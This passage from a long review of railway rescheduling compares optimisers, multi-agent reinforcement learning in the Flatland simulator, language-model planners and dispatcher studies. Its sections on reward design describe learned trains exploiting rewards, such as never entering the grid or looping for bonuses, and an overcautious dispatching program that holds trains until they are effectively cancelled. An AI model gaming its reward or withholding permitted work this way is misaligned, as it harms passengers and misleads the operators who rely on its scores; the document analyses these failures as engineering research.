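These averages imply that the ordinary central optimiser also reduced delay by about a quarter compared with first come, first served (0.72 ÷ 0.96 = 0.75). Replacing a simple rule with an optimiser made far more difference than the choice of optimiser.

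The test also suggests that a large optimality gap need not cause much extra delay. With three minutes per plan, the central optimiser left an average gap of almost 20 per cent, but its trains finished with only about 4 per cent more delay than the self-organising ones. Part of the gap was probably due to a weak lower bound, and replanning every five minutes gave the optimiser repeated chances to correct a poor decision. The self-organising agents proved almost all their plans optimal because each dealt with about 10 neighbours, while the central optimiser handled up to 40 trains at once. Splitting the problem could have produced incompatible plans, but the control centre had to repair the merged plan in only 3.5 per cent of cases.

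The Austrian infrastructure manager, ÖBB Infra, and the Software Competence Center Hagenberg set a computing limit of 120 seconds for their prototype, which resolved conflicts involving up to 79 trains in under 10 seconds. One of its methods, safe interval path planning, finds a route for each train through the periods when track is free. Another, large neighbourhood search, repeatedly selects a group of trains and replans them together. FP1 MOTIONAL reports the prototype's computing times but not train delays, so a railway would still need to check the quality of its plans.

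### Taking over and handing back

ÖBB's prototype uses management by exception, the veto arrangement described earlier. It marks each conflict on a map, and selecting the marker shows the details and a countdown to automatic resolution. If the dispatcher steps in, the automation pauses. The dispatcher can then compare alternative solutions on the map, and choose and confirm one with two clicks. The developers expect this to move dispatchers from active control to passive supervision, which would let them cover larger areas. Testing the algorithms in a simulator cannot show whether a dispatcher covering a larger area would notice a bad proposal before the countdown ended.

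Mermec, an Italian supplier, built two modes into its program. In semi-automatic mode, the operator approves each solution and the automatic function takes over only in emergencies. In fully automatic mode, solutions need no approval. RFI, the Italian infrastructure manager, evaluated the program and rated its workflow as intuitive. RFI also found that the program consistently respected operational constraints, a basic requirement for any system that must work around people's decisions.

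The Spanish company Indra intends its automatic conflict resolution for periods with many conflicts. In a laboratory test with real timetable and network data from the Tallinn to Paldiski line in Estonia, the program resolved conflicts until traffic was stable, then returned to manual resolution. Indra considers manual resolution more effective at that point because experienced dispatchers have a wider range of methods.

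Mermec's semi-automatic mode and Indra's program both give the software more to do when the operator has the least time. British signallers sometimes do the opposite and turn off ARS in extreme disruption, because it lacks information that they receive by telephone. Both approaches are reasonable, but tests in a simulator will tend to favour the software, because the simulation includes no telephone calls and the program already has all the information available.

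The work package behind the ÖBB, Mermec, Indra and SNCF demonstrations aims only for technology readiness level 5, according to Europe's Rail's *TE17 Enabler 17*. On the nine-level scale used in EU research, level 5 means that a technology has been validated in a relevant environment. Demonstrating a prototype in operation is level 7.

### How a program learns to run a train

An optimiser searches for a new plan each time traffic changes. Reinforcement learning does most of the computing in advance, during training. A program tries actions in a simulator, receives a number called a reward, and gradually adjusts itself to collect more reward. Once trained, it can choose actions quickly.

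A system built for the German railway initiative Digitale Schiene Deutschland is a good example. Schneider, Roets and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Railway Capacity and Traffic Management Using Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe what it does for one train:

- The state is the situation on the railway, including the positions and speeds of trains and the settings of points. The program receives only part of it. A branching diagram of the track ahead shows nearby trains and possible routes, and a summary covers trains further away.
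- The actions are to choose one of several preset speeds and to set the next points.
- The reward is 1 for each stop the train reaches and 1 for its final destination.

Nothing in this reward measures delay directly. The program still prefers to arrive quickly because later rewards count for less. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the program tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

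where γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. Each step in the training simulation lasted 20 seconds. With γ at 0.99, for instance, a stop reached after 10 minutes would be worth 0.74 and one reached after 20 minutes 0.55. A minute lost therefore costs something whether the train is early or late, and a full express counts the same as an empty one. A dispatcher would treat those cases differently.

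Controlling every train with one program is impractical because 40 trains with five possible actions each would have about 9 × 10²⁷ combinations of actions at every step. Multi-agent reinforcement learning treats each train as a separate agent that chooses only its own action. In the German system, all the agents share one neural network, so each agent also learns from the others' experience. But each agent has to act without knowing what the others will do. Schneider and colleagues suggest adding an explicit reward for cooperation.

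The researchers trained the system for 13 million steps, or about eight years of simulated operation, in 72 hours of computing. They then tested it on a simulation of the Magdeburg network, with 29 stations and 343 kilometres of track. The simulator models acceleration, braking and individual points. In 100 scenarios with 10 trains around one busy station, every train reached all its stops and its destination. In 72 scenarios on the full network, with 17 to 41 trains, 94 per cent of trains did. When the researchers blocked a heavily used track, the figure was also 94 per cent, and the system moved other trains out of the way of the diverted ones.

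On the full network, about one train in 17 did not complete its journey. The only baseline was a greedy program that runs each train at maximum speed, picks among possible routes at random and never waits for another train. It completed 14 per cent of journeys without the blockage and 16 per cent with it. Beating it shows that the agents had learned to coordinate, an achievement in traffic simulated in such detail, but even a first-come, first-served rule would have been a harder test.

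The comparison with optimisation is weaker still. Schneider and colleagues took under 30 seconds to compute schedules covering an average of 42 minutes of traffic, and they cite earlier work for the claim that optimisation takes exponentially longer as problems grow. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) reports that classical methods take over an hour with 35 trains. Methods that build a complete schedule at this level of detail may be that slow, but rescheduling in general is not, since ÖBB's prototype handled 79 trains in under 10 seconds and the Siemens optimiser needs at most 20 seconds for a two-hour plan. Nobody has reported running the learned system and a good optimiser on the same Magdeburg scenarios.

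### Flatland and its competitions

Flatland makes such comparisons easier. It is a free, simplified railway simulator that began at the Swiss Federal Railways, with track laid out on a grid of square cells. *The FLATLAND Framework* (Manuel Schneider, 2025) reports that by February 2025 the simulator had featured in more than 100 papers and its competitions had drawn over 4,000 submissions. According to *Flatland-RL* (2020), it differs from other tests of multi-agent learning because it may involve more than 100 agents and the rails severely limit where each can go.

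Laurent, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Flatland Competition 2020*, describe the rules of one competition. At each step, a train can go forward, turn left, turn right, stop or carry on as before. It cannot reverse. Trains break down at random for 20 to 50 steps, and two trains that meet head-on block each other for the rest of the run. Each train loses one point for every step before it reaches its destination, including steps it spends waiting to enter the grid. Apart from a small bonus when every train arrives, the score for a run is

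s = 1 − (average steps per train) / (time limit),

where a train that never arrives counts as taking the full time limit.

This score can be the same for two very different results. Suppose one program gets 80 per cent of trains to their destinations after a quarter of the available time and strands the rest. Its score is 1 − (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1), or 0.6. A slower program that gets every train to its destination after 40 per cent of the time also scores 0.6, though most railways would much prefer it.

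The final ranking added up the scores from all the runs a program could complete in eight hours, so fast programs had a further advantage.

| Entry | Method | Trains that arrived | Runs attempted | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An_Old_Driver | Optimisation | 98.6% | 363 | 297.5 |
| JBR_HSE | Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 336 | 214.2 |
| Netcetera | Reinforcement learning | 88.1% | 229 | 181.5 |

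JBR_HSE was the best machine-learning entry even though more than a fifth of its trains never arrived. Netcetera got a larger share of its trains to their destinations but was slower, so it attempted fewer runs. Because runs became harder as the competition went on, it also missed many of the most difficult ones.

The optimisation entry won on every measure in the table. It planned trains one at a time in order of priority, then improved the plan with large neighbourhood search, a method also used in ÖBB's prototype. When a train broke down, the program could fall back on a rule that keeps trains in their planned order at every location, which guarantees that all of them eventually arrive. The learned entries had no equivalent guarantee. *Self-Organizing Railway Traffic Management* mentions this lack and the difficulty of explaining learned decisions as reasons why such methods appeal less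 to the industry.

In May 2026, *Flatland-rl* (Egli, 2026) announced a new competition on rescheduling under random disruptions. The competition encourages reinforcement learning but also accepts optimisation programs. The main measure is again a normalised total of rewards, according to the Flatland Association's *Evaluation Metrics*.

### Rewards that teach trains to stay put

A single reward at the destination gives a program little guidance while it is learning, so the 2020 teams added smaller rewards and penalties. Laurent and colleagues describe two resulting risks that teams had to guard against, but do not report how often either occurred. If penalties are too severe, trains may learn never to enter the grid. If the reward for an intermediate goal is too large, trains may collect it repeatedly and never reach their destinations.

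JBR_HSE's reward shows how narrow the margin can be. For each train it was

0.01 × (cells closer to the destination) − 5 if in deadlock + 10 on arrival.

If the deadlock penalty applies once and the small reward for progress is ignored, a train that enters the grid with probability p of ending in deadlock has an expected reward of 10(1 − p) − 5p, or 10 − 15p. A train that stays outside gets nothing, so entering is worthwhile as long as p is below two-thirds. If a designer raised the penalty to 90 to discourage deadlock, the expected reward would fall to 10 − 100p. Entering would then be worthwhile only if p was below one in ten, so trains would learn to stay outside in heavy traffic.

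The progress term is harder to exploit. A train that goes round a loop gains reward as it approaches its destination and loses the same amount as it moves away, so circling gives it no net reward. A reward for passing each junction would let a train collect more on every lap.

Holding a train back is sometimes justified. The leading teams all limited the number of trains on the grid, because too many trains block one another. JBR_HSE trained a separate program to predict whether each train would arrive, and at first let a train leave only if the predicted probability was above 92 per cent. Netcetera's team considered its own system too cautious in large networks. Human dispatchers also hold trains outside congested stations, but they are accountable if a train never runs.

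### Learned dispatchers in 2026

In *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) treated the decision to hold a train back as a separate learning task. In Flatland, the same "forward" action starts a train and moves it along the track. When they examined a trained program, fewer than 15 per cent of its forward actions were departures. A program that learns everything at once therefore gets plenty of practice at steering but little at timing departures, even though a badly timed departure can cause an irreversible deadlock.

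The Maze-Flatland system splits the job between two programs. A dispatching program decides whether to send a train or wait one step, based on how crowded the network is and how far the train's two shortest routes overlap with those of trains already running. After departure, a routing program takes over, and at each junction it can keep the train on its planned route, switch it to another or stop it. The researchers call the design semi-hierarchical because the dispatching program always acts first and never regains control of a train.

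Both programs learned mainly by imitation. A search method tried many possible continuations of a run, and the programs learned to copy its choices for trains that had arrived. The dispatching program's first examples came from a simple rule that delays any train facing an immediate conflict.

Castagna and colleagues tested the system at five levels of difficulty, with 7 to 80 trains and 50 random cases at each level. With 80 trains, about half reached their destinations and no more than four, on average, became deadlocked. Roughly 36 did neither, and many of those never departed. The dispatching program cannot cancel a train, but it can keep holding it until too little time remains for the journey.

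The deadlock rate of 5 per cent or less therefore means little unless cancellations are also counted, because a program that sent no trains would have a deadlock rate of zero. Castagna and colleagues attribute the cancellations to a cautious dispatching program and to the short time available in each run. The simple rule behind the program's first examples may have made it more cautious. The programs learned by copying successful journeys, so they were not exploiting a badly designed reward, but the effect on passengers would be the same.

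The study also compares Maze-Flatland with the method that won in 2020. The older method brought the most trains to their destinations at the two easiest levels. Maze-Flatland did better in heavier traffic, where Castagna and colleagues say it nearly doubled the number of arrivals compared with the baselines. They attribute the older method's poor results to train speed. All their trains moved one cell per step, which put about 64 on the network at once, whereas they say the original tests included slower trains that spread the traffic out. But Laurent and colleagues say the 2020 trains also moved one cell per step. Until someone establishes which differences between the tests matter, the result is weak evidence that learning has overtaken optimisation.

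Another approach is to learn from an optimiser. In *Imitation-Guided World Models for Multi-agent Train Rescheduling*, Bourgeat, Legrain and Cappart (2026) first train a neural network to copy a solver that uses information about the whole rail network. They then refine it with a world model, a learned imitation of the simulator in which the program can practise with less computation. On difficult Flatland problems, this improved performance by up to 23 per cent over MAMBA, an earlier method that also uses a world model. This best-case figure compares two learned systems and does not show how well the new one performs against the solver it was trained to copy.

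Bourgeat and colleagues say such solvers cannot be deployed directly because they assume a view of the whole network. This would be a serious obstacle if each train had to decide for itself, but a control centre already has that view for its own area, and the ÖBB, Siemens and SNCF optimisers rely on it. The case for learned agents is stronger across the boundaries between areas, where no single centre has a view of both sides.

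Researchers have also begun to put formal limits on what learned agents may do. A shield is a program that checks each proposed action and blocks any that would break a stated rule. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies shields to Flatland through "contracts" between trains, which may, for example, require one train to yield to another, and the trains together must avoid deadlock. The test uses a single-track layout in which nothing random happens once the scenario is fixed. A control area with breakdowns and dozens of trains would be much harder to cover. Still, a rule against deadlock is more dependable than a penalty for it, because a program can always accept the penalty to get a larger reward.

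### Language models as dispatchers

The Spanish supplier ENYSE uses language models to work out the plan, while other products use them to make traffic management software easier to operate. Conventional forecasting algorithms detect the conflicts. One language model, the Solver, then proposes a resolution, and a second, the Critic, challenges it. According to FP1 MOTIONAL, the system produces one or more solutions in less than a minute and ranks them by how little delay they cause. ADIF, the Spanish infrastructure manager, supplied the network data.

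The network controller has to approve each solution, so ENYSE calls the system semi-automatic. The company designed this application for depots and terminal stations and was still testing it. ENYSE has published no figures on how often the Solver is wrong, how often the Critic detects the errors, or how the plans compare with an optimiser's.

Using one model to check another's plan can catch mistakes, but both may miss the same ones, particularly if they were trained on the same scenarios. Railways can still use a separate, ordinary program to check the plan for conflicts. A language model might be more useful for reading information that is hard to put into an optimiser, such as a written note about a faulty train. Testing this would require a simulator in which staff send such notes.

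### What the simulators leave out

Castagna and colleagues state that their study does not consider safety and assumes flawless communication between trains. Flatland has no harmful collisions, since trains that meet head-on simply stop. Schneider and colleagues leave collision prevention to a separate protection system, as real railways do. The arrival rates and delay figures above are therefore not evidence about safety.

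Closed-loop tests also leave out the people who override the software. The simulator carries out the whole plan, whereas a signaller in a control centre may set a different route, hold a train because of a telephone call, or leave a restriction in place after the reason for it has gone. Researchers could simulate some of these interventions with little effort by fixing a few train orders at random during each run and measuring how much delay the rescheduler then adds or avoids. This would at least show how a program handles constraints imposed from outside, though not when real signallers would impose them.

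The test at Saint-Lazare shows that an optimiser can cope with imprecise data, but not whether it can cope with missing facts. In most closed-loop tests, the simulator and the rescheduler start from the same description of the track, so a platform that is closed in the simulator is also closed in the rescheduler's data. A harder test would close a platform in the simulator but leave it open in the rescheduler's data, then check whether the rescheduler kept sending trains there.

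Simulations without human operators can still include passengers. Pascariu, Sfeir and colleagues (2026), in *An integrated passenger–traffic simulation framework for evaluating rail management optimization*, added them to the rail simulator OpenTrack for three hours of suburban traffic in Copenhagen, with about 243 trains and 15,910 passengers. When delays grow, simulated passengers decide whether to change their route, and the optimiser receives the new passenger flows along with the train positions. Researchers can then count missed connections and crowded platforms as well as late trains, and test what happens when the optimiser uses wrong predictions of where passengers will go.

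Nobody has done the same for road users or track workers in the tests described here. A plan that holds a train just before a level crossing may keep the road closed for longer, and some drivers or pedestrians may lose patience. If the simulator counts only train delay, it will rate that plan the same as one that holds the train elsewhere. Track workers may depend on a gap between two trains that a signaller has promised them. If nobody has entered the promise in the system, the rescheduler may treat the gap as free track and use it for a late train, and the simulation would count that as an improvement.

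## Interviews and task studies: what dispatchers aim for

Simulations usually score a plan by train delay, but dispatchers and signallers have other aims as well. In two studies, one American and one British, researchers recorded these aims by watching staff at work and asking them to explain their decisions.

The American study was a cognitive task analysis, which sets out the knowledge and decisions a job requires. Roth, Malsch and Multer carried it out in 1998 for the Federal Railroad Administration and described it in *Understanding How Train Dispatchers Manage and Control Trains* (2001). They spent two days beside dispatchers at Amtrak's centre in Boston, which mainly handled passenger trains, then interviewed three of its dispatchers for about two hours each. They also interviewed the centre's superintendent, and a train driver in the cab during a scheduled run. They spent a day at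 Conrail's centre in Pittsburgh to test whether the findings held for freight, then two more days in Boston.

In Britain, Balfe interviewed eight signallers at five signalling centres and two former signallers who had managed such centres. The interviews took place at the signallers' workstations and typically lasted 40 minutes to an hour. Balfe also analysed eight videos, averaging about three hours each, that University College London researchers made at Liverpool Street in 1999. The researchers were studying signallers' strategies in general, so remarks about ARS came up without prompting.

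Both studies are old and the software has changed since, but crews still reach their working-hour limits and some trains are still too long for some platforms.

### Aims beyond delay

The Boston dispatchers' first duty was to protect trains and people on the track. After that, they had to keep passenger trains within five minutes of the timetable, fit in freight and special trains, and find gaps for track workers. Trains running on time needed little thought, because the timetable already set where they would pass one another. Dispatchers faced hard decisions when trains ran late, track went out of use or someone made an unplanned request.

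Crew hours can change the order of trains. An American crew could work for at most 12 hours, so a dispatcher might delay one train to get another through before its crew reached the limit. A train's next job can also change the order. When two trains were heading for a neighbouring area, an experienced dispatcher would ask the dispatcher there which to send first, and the dispatcher there would want the one that had to turn round and leave again straight away. A slow inspection vehicle had to check the track every 72 hours, and it could go ahead of a freight train as that limit approached.

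An otherwise good plan can fail if a platform change confuses passengers. One Boston dispatcher sent a passenger train around a slow-moving special vehicle by a route that seemed to add little delay. The route used a different platform at the next station, and nobody had told the passengers. Boarding took so long that the train lost nine minutes and delayed another train that was waiting to pass it. When the usual platform was unavailable, dispatchers tried to pick one very far from it, because passengers are more likely to board the wrong train if the change is small. A rescheduler that penalised moves by distance from the planned platform would instead favour nearby platforms.

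Much of the knowledge behind these decisions was not on any screen. Dispatchers knew which drivers could make up time, where ice on the platforms would slow boarding, and which timetables had slack. In one case, a dispatcher let a train approaching the terminal go before one that was leaving it 15 minutes late, because the approaching train had no slack and the departing train had a long journey in which to recover. An optimiser could make the same choice only if its data included how much delay each train could recover.

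Dispatchers also valued a stable plan. They used the timetable to work out where trains would pass and which tracks they would use, and tried to keep these arrangements the same every day, whoever was on duty. According to Roth and colleagues, they coordinated this informally and in their own time.

Signallers try not to bring a train up to a red signal unnecessarily, because the driver might miss it. One signaller told Balfe that ARS routinely brought trains up to red signals needlessly. Another, at Liverpool Street, found it "infuriating" that ARS waited until the last minute to set a route in case a more important train came along. Engineers had programmed ARS to keep its options open in this way, which Balfe thinks probably explains the first complaint too. Setting a route early gives the driver a clear run but commits the junction, so avoiding red signals sometimes conflicts with keeping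 options open. The Boston dispatchers kept their options open by considering, before they let workers onto the track, how quickly the workers could clear it if a train came early.

Roth and colleagues' sample of decisions and the factors influencing them includes neither connections between trains nor fairness between companies. This is only weak evidence that dispatchers do not care about them. Amtrak ran both the Boston centre and many of the trains the centre controlled, and a standing rule put passenger trains ahead of freight, which settled many disputes between companies in advance. Fairness would be more likely to come up in Germany, because DB InfraGO has a duty not to discriminate.

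Total weighted delay does not directly include any of these other aims. The mathematical model described earlier could represent most of them if someone supplied the data.

| Aim | How a rescheduler could represent it |
|---|---|
| Get a crew to its destination within permitted hours | A latest time for the train to arrive |
| Have a train ready for its next trip | A minimum time between its arrival and next departure |
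| Hold a connection | A penalty if the second train leaves too early |
| Avoid confusing passengers | A penalty for late platform changes, and longer stops after them |
| Avoid unnecessary red signals | A penalty for unplanned stops, in a model that includes signals |
| Give track workers time | A closure that includes time to clear the track |
| Treat companies fairly | A limit on how much of the delay falls on any one company |
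| Keep options open | A comparison of plans under several possible forecasts |

Each addition makes the problem bigger, and somebody has to set a weight for each penalty by deciding how many minutes of delay a missed connection or a red signal should count as.

### Four sources of disagreement

A signaller who overrides the software may be pursuing an aim that the objective function leaves out. Britain introduced the Public Performance Measure after engineers had designed ARS. The measure penalises trains that arrive 5 or more minutes late. Suppose one order of trains makes two trains 4 minutes late each, while the other keeps one on time and makes the other 6 minutes late. If both trains had equal weight, ARS would select the second order, because the total delay is 6 minutes rather than 8. A signaller working to the measure would choose the first, because neither train incurs a penalty.

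Signallers and ARS may also share an aim but weigh it differently. At Liverpool Street, a signaller complained that a freight train gained priority as it got later, until it crossed in front of express trains and made them brake. ARS uses tables of weights that engineers draw up for each workstation. The same signaller said that the design dated from about 1988 or 1989 and left out later policies on priority. Changing the tables is expensive and requires extensive testing, so signallers mostly learn where the weights are wrong and work around them.

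Sometimes the signaller or ARS lacks relevant information that the other has. ARS can give priority to a train that is unable to move, then hold every train that conflicts with it. Several trains stop, and the signaller has to work out which one is causing the hold-up and take it out of ARS. In one of the videos, a signaller did this with train 5D11, which had nowhere to go and was delaying others.

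The software can have better information than the signaller or dispatcher. Another signaller saw ARS send a train in an unexpected direction and assumed it was a mistake, but the timetable showed that the train's route had changed and the routing was correct. In Boston, a dispatcher forgot that a train had an extra locomotive and sent it to its usual platform, which was too short for it. The end of the train blocked trains on two other tracks from leaving. A program with the correct train length could have prevented this.

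The last source of disagreement is that signallers plan further ahead than ARS. One signaller told Balfe that a good signaller should be about "six trains ahead". ARS considers conflicts only as they arise, so its decisions can change quickly. One signaller asked why a freight train was waiting and learned that ARS was holding it for another train. Thirty seconds later, ARS set the freight train's route. Dispatchers in Boston also watched trains in neighbouring territories and listened to radio calls meant for other people. From these calls, they sometimes learned about a failing locomotive before anyone reported it to them.

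With newer reschedulers, the difference may be reversed. A program that plans two hours ahead might hold a train now to prevent a conflict that the signaller has not yet noticed. The hold would look like a pointless delay to the signaller.

These four sources need different remedies. A missing aim requires a new term in the objective function, and a wrong weight requires a new value. A missing fact has to reach the program or the signaller, whichever lacks it. A difference in horizon requires the program to look further ahead or to show the signaller what it has found. But the record of an override usually shows only what the signaller did, not why. A signaller who holds back a late freight train may think freight matters less, know that the train has a fault, or foresee trouble at the next junction. If engineers treated every such case as evidence of a wrong weight, they would lower the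 priority of all freight trains because one had faulty brakes.

### Giving the dispatcher's intentions to the software

Balfe compiled twelve principles of good automation from earlier research. Automation should be reliable, competent, visible, observable, understandable, directable, robust, accountable, resistant to errors and tolerant of them. It should also allow operators to act ahead of events and protect their skills from decline. The resulting recommendations for signalling emphasise giving signallers feedback and letting them direct what the automation does next, both of which ARS does poorly.

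ARS did offer one way to direct many trains at once, through contingency plans that engineers had programmed and signallers could activate when part of the track was blocked. None of the signallers seems ever to have used one. Most did not know which plans existed, and had no time to look them up during a disruption. The plans were also too crude. One former signaller wanted to keep certain groups of trains off a blocked junction, but the available plan would have closed the whole line. He needed a way to build a plan from smaller instructions. Dutch signallers had something closer to this, since they could change the timetable during a disruption and the route-setting software then followed the new version.

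A Chinese project applies the same idea to an optimiser. KeAi's *Advancements in Railway System Management* (2023) describes a framework that Wenhao Zhu and colleagues developed for high-speed lines, where dispatchers do most of the rescheduling themselves and are struggling with a growing workload. The dispatcher proposes changes to the original timetable or to an already adjusted one. The program translates each instruction into changes to the mathematical model and calculates a new timetable. The dispatcher reviews the result and can ask for further changes until satisfied.

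The researchers built a demonstration system, RTARS (real-time timetable automatic rescheduling system). KeAi, the publisher of their paper, says it was successfully implemented at the Beijing Railway Administration but gives no figures for train delay or for how many rounds dispatchers needed. Stopping when the dispatcher is satisfied makes the system easy to accept, but it does not show that the final timetable is better than the program's first proposal.

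An instruction such as "Send B first" can be hard to interpret. It could mean that B must go first whatever happens, that B's delay matters more than the program assumes, or that A will not be ready. In the earlier two-train example, suppose the dispatcher sends B first because A's driver is expected five minutes late. That is the right decision, since it causes 11 minutes of total delay instead of 14. But if the driver arrives on time, sending A first would cause only 4. A program that had recorded a fixed order would still send B first, while one that had recorded the driver's expected arrival could change the order as soon as someone corrected the time.

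Three of the researchers on Zhu's project also worked on a follow-up the same year, *Dynamic constraint and objective generation approach for real-time train rescheduling model* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2023), which deals with producing new constraints and objectives as people interact with the program. Distinguishing the two is useful because a constraint holds however much delay it causes, whereas a change to the objective allows the program to choose a different plan when the traffic changes.

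Zhu's team also planned to work on recognising dispatchers' intentions, which remains difficult. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) cite Zhu's framework in *Intelligent human-computer interactive training assistant system for rail systems* and list quantifying dispatchers' expertise among the problems facing high-speed railways. They use a language model to train dispatchers through conversation and questions about railway knowledge, rather than to turn instructions into timetables during live operation. This is less risky because an instructor can correct a wrong answer before it affects a train.

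In the framework by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, from the European project AI4REALNET, the system would learn from the operator. It could pick up aims that nobody has written down, but it could also learn the wrong lesson. If a dispatcher holds a train because of a telephone call that the system has no record of, the system may learn to hold similar trains when there has been no call. Asking the dispatcher for a brief reason would help, although the busiest dispatchers would be the least likely to give one. One Boston dispatcher estimated that he handled 178 communications in an eight-hour shift, or one every 2.7 minutes.

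### Stated aims and actual choices

According to Roth and colleagues, experts can readily state their rules of thumb but find it hard to recall the complications that lead to exceptions. On their second visit to Boston, the researchers therefore looked for cases that seemed to contradict what dispatchers had told them, and tried to find out why. This makes the study's account more reliable than interviews alone, but it is still based on a small number of people. The centre's head of operations chose the dispatchers to be observed, partly for their experience and partly for their ability to explain their decisions. The study therefore describes what good dispatchers can do, and less skilled ones may work differently.

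Signallers' accounts of ARS have a similar weakness. Many told Balfe that it was inconsistent, and one said it might treat the same late train differently on two successive days. ARS follows fixed rules, so something in the traffic or the data must have been different, as the signaller suspected. Such remarks are good evidence that signallers could not predict ARS, which is a serious problem for anyone supervising it, but poor evidence that its decisions were bad. One signaller found ARS very predictable at a centre where it followed the timetable and did not try to resolve conflicts.

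Signallers' expectations may also have influenced their answers. Before ARS arrived, some had heard that it would more or less do the job for them, and were disappointed. Another had heard early on that it was only good for setting routes, and said this was partly why he had never trusted it.

The signallers all agreed that ARS could not decide priority between trains as well as they could. They may well have been right, since they had information that ARS lacked and could consider several trains at once. But neither they nor Balfe compared the delays each decision would have caused. A signaller who overrides ARS never sees what would have happened otherwise, so if the trains run well, the override looks justified even if ARS would have done better.

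Experience does not remove this problem, because dispatchers rarely get to try the same situation twice. The Boston dispatcher whose platform change lost nine minutes found out that the plan had gone wrong, but a dispatcher who held a train for three minutes when one would have been enough might never know. To find out whose choice was better, researchers would need to run the same traffic twice, once with each decision, and score the results on the dispatcher's aims as well as the program's objective.

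## Simulator experiments with signallers and dispatchers

Simulators let researchers compare how the same signaller handles the same late trains with and without automation, whereas on a real railway each situation occurs only once. Three experiments made this comparison with working staff. A British one from 2015 studied ARS, and two reported in 2026 studied automatic train driving in the Netherlands and a support tool for track faults in Sweden. Automation reduced workload in Britain and Sweden but increased it in the Netherlands.

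### Six signallers and a closed platform

Balfe and colleagues recruited six signallers from a large London signal box, all men with at least five years' experience there. Staff shortages ruled out a larger group. The signallers used a training simulator that works like a real workstation, with a section of timetable they knew from their daily work.

Each signaller worked the same half-hour of traffic three times: once setting every route by hand, once with fixed automatic routes and once with ARS. The order varied between signallers so practice would not favour one way of working. After 15 minutes, a researcher in the next room announced that a platform at a busy station had closed, and the signaller had to send trains around it.

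Every two minutes, signallers rated their workload aloud on the Integrated Workload Scale, which runs from 1 ("not demanding") to 9 ("work too demanding"). An observer recorded what they were doing and whether they sat up or leaned back to watch the screens. The simulator scored each half-hour against the timetable. The times in the table are averages per 15 minutes.

| Measure | ARS | Fixed automatic routes | Manual |
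|---|---|---|---|
| Score against the timetable | 84.8% | 81.8% | 75.2% |
| Workload before the closure | 1.77 | 3.31 | 4.40 |
| Workload after the closure | 3.69 | 4.37 | 5.52 |
| Time using the trackerball | 108 s | 185 s | 389 s |
| Time leaning back and watching | 365 s | 236 s | 22 s |
| Time placing reminders | 14 s | 3 s | 2 s |

Signallers rated their workload lower with ARS after the platform had closed than with manual signalling when nothing was wrong. But workload rose most with ARS, and its advantage over manual signalling shrank from 2.6 points to 1.8. Human-factors researchers call automation "clumsy" if it helps most when there is little to do. The term only partly fits ARS, which kept setting routes in the rest of the area during the disruption.

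Before the closure, signallers using ARS had little to do for much of the time. Afterwards, they had to protect the platform and route trains around it manually. Balfe and colleagues suggest that part of the extra workload came from the mental effort of becoming involved again. When signalling manually, they had been following every train all along.

Most of the improvement in the timetable score came from fixed automatic routes, which don't need software that makes decisions. They scored 6.7 points more than manual signalling, and ARS added another 3. That further gain could be due to chance, and two of the six signallers did better with fixed routes than with ARS. Manual signalling may have scored worst because selecting every route takes time. The experiment is therefore good evidence for automating routine route setting, but weak evidence that ARS chooses well between late trains. The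 clearest advantage of ARS was that the six signallers' scores were much closer together with it.

The simulator gave one score for the whole half-hour, so it did not separately measure how well the signallers did after the platform closed. The disruption was also unusually simple. Balfe and colleagues chose one that needed few telephone calls, because calls add to workload and could have hidden the effect of automation. They also avoided situations in which signallers would have to apply safety rules, because a signaller applying a rule wrongly would have raised ethical concerns.

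Handling calls and applying rules are a large part of the work in a real disruption, and ARS cannot help with either. *Optimizing Rail Signaler Disruption Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Michaelsen and Grippenkoven) cites a case study in England, Switzerland and Austria in which signallers reported neglecting less critical tasks during disruptions. They complained that automation did not support them well enough then and that they did not need it in normal operation. The London experiment makes ARS look better, but it left out the work these signallers found hardest.

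### Reminders as a way to steer ARS

Signallers spent about five times as long placing reminders with ARS as with fixed automatic routes, and about seven times as long as with manual signalling, although they had to protect the closed platform in all three cases. Balfe and colleagues conclude that signallers placed the extra reminders to control ARS. The researchers had not expected this kind of disruption to increase that use of reminders so much.

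Some of the extra reminders may simply have been for safety. In manual signalling, a train goes towards the closed platform only if the signaller selects that route, so a reminder only guards against the signaller's own mistakes. ARS keeps setting routes from the timetable, so the signaller has to block every route it might use to the platform. The observers recorded how long signallers spent on reminders but not why they placed each one, so the experiment cannot show which reminders were for safety.

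Using reminders both to control ARS and to protect track workers creates a risk. A signaller might place one reminder to make ARS hold a freight train until an express has passed, and another nearby to protect people working on the track. The first should come off in three minutes, but the second must stay until the workers are clear. If the two look alike, a colleague who takes over the workstation may not know which is which, and removing the wrong one would allow ARS to set a route towards the workers. Frequent use for convenience could also make signallers less careful with all reminders.

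Reminders are also a crude way to control traffic, because a signaller who wants to delay one train has to hold up every train at that signal until the reminder comes off.

The ambiguity would also cause trouble for a newer rescheduler. If the program treated every reminder as a track closure, it would divert trains to avoid track that was only briefly blocked. If it ignored reminders, it would plan trains over track where nobody could set a route.

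A separate command to hold a train would avoid most of this. The signaller could apply it to one train with an expiry time, and use reminders only for safety. ARS already lets a signaller take a single train out of automatic control, but the signaller must then set all of that train's routes by hand. A reminder is quicker, which probably explains why signallers prefer it.

### Automatic driving and extra work for traffic staff

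The Dutch experiment automated driving. ProRail, which manages the Dutch rail network, wanted to know how traffic staff would work with trains that start, run and stop by themselves while a driver supervises in the cab. *D32.4* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), a report for a European research project, describes the experiment and its effects on staff.

Seven teams took part, each with two signallers, one dispatcher and one driver. (Dressler and colleagues call the signallers traffic controllers and the dispatchers network controllers.) FP1 MOTIONAL reports 28 operators, which is the number of places, but only 26 took part because two were ill and a simulation expert stood in. The simulated line ran from Hoofddorp to Weesp through Schiphol Airport station.

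In the morning, each team worked through two sessions with today's trains. In one, several trains ran 6, 7 or 10 minutes late. In the other, after ten normal minutes, police action stopped a train from leaving Schiphol and a set of points failed at Diemen Zuid. After lunch, the team repeated both sessions with every train driving automatically.

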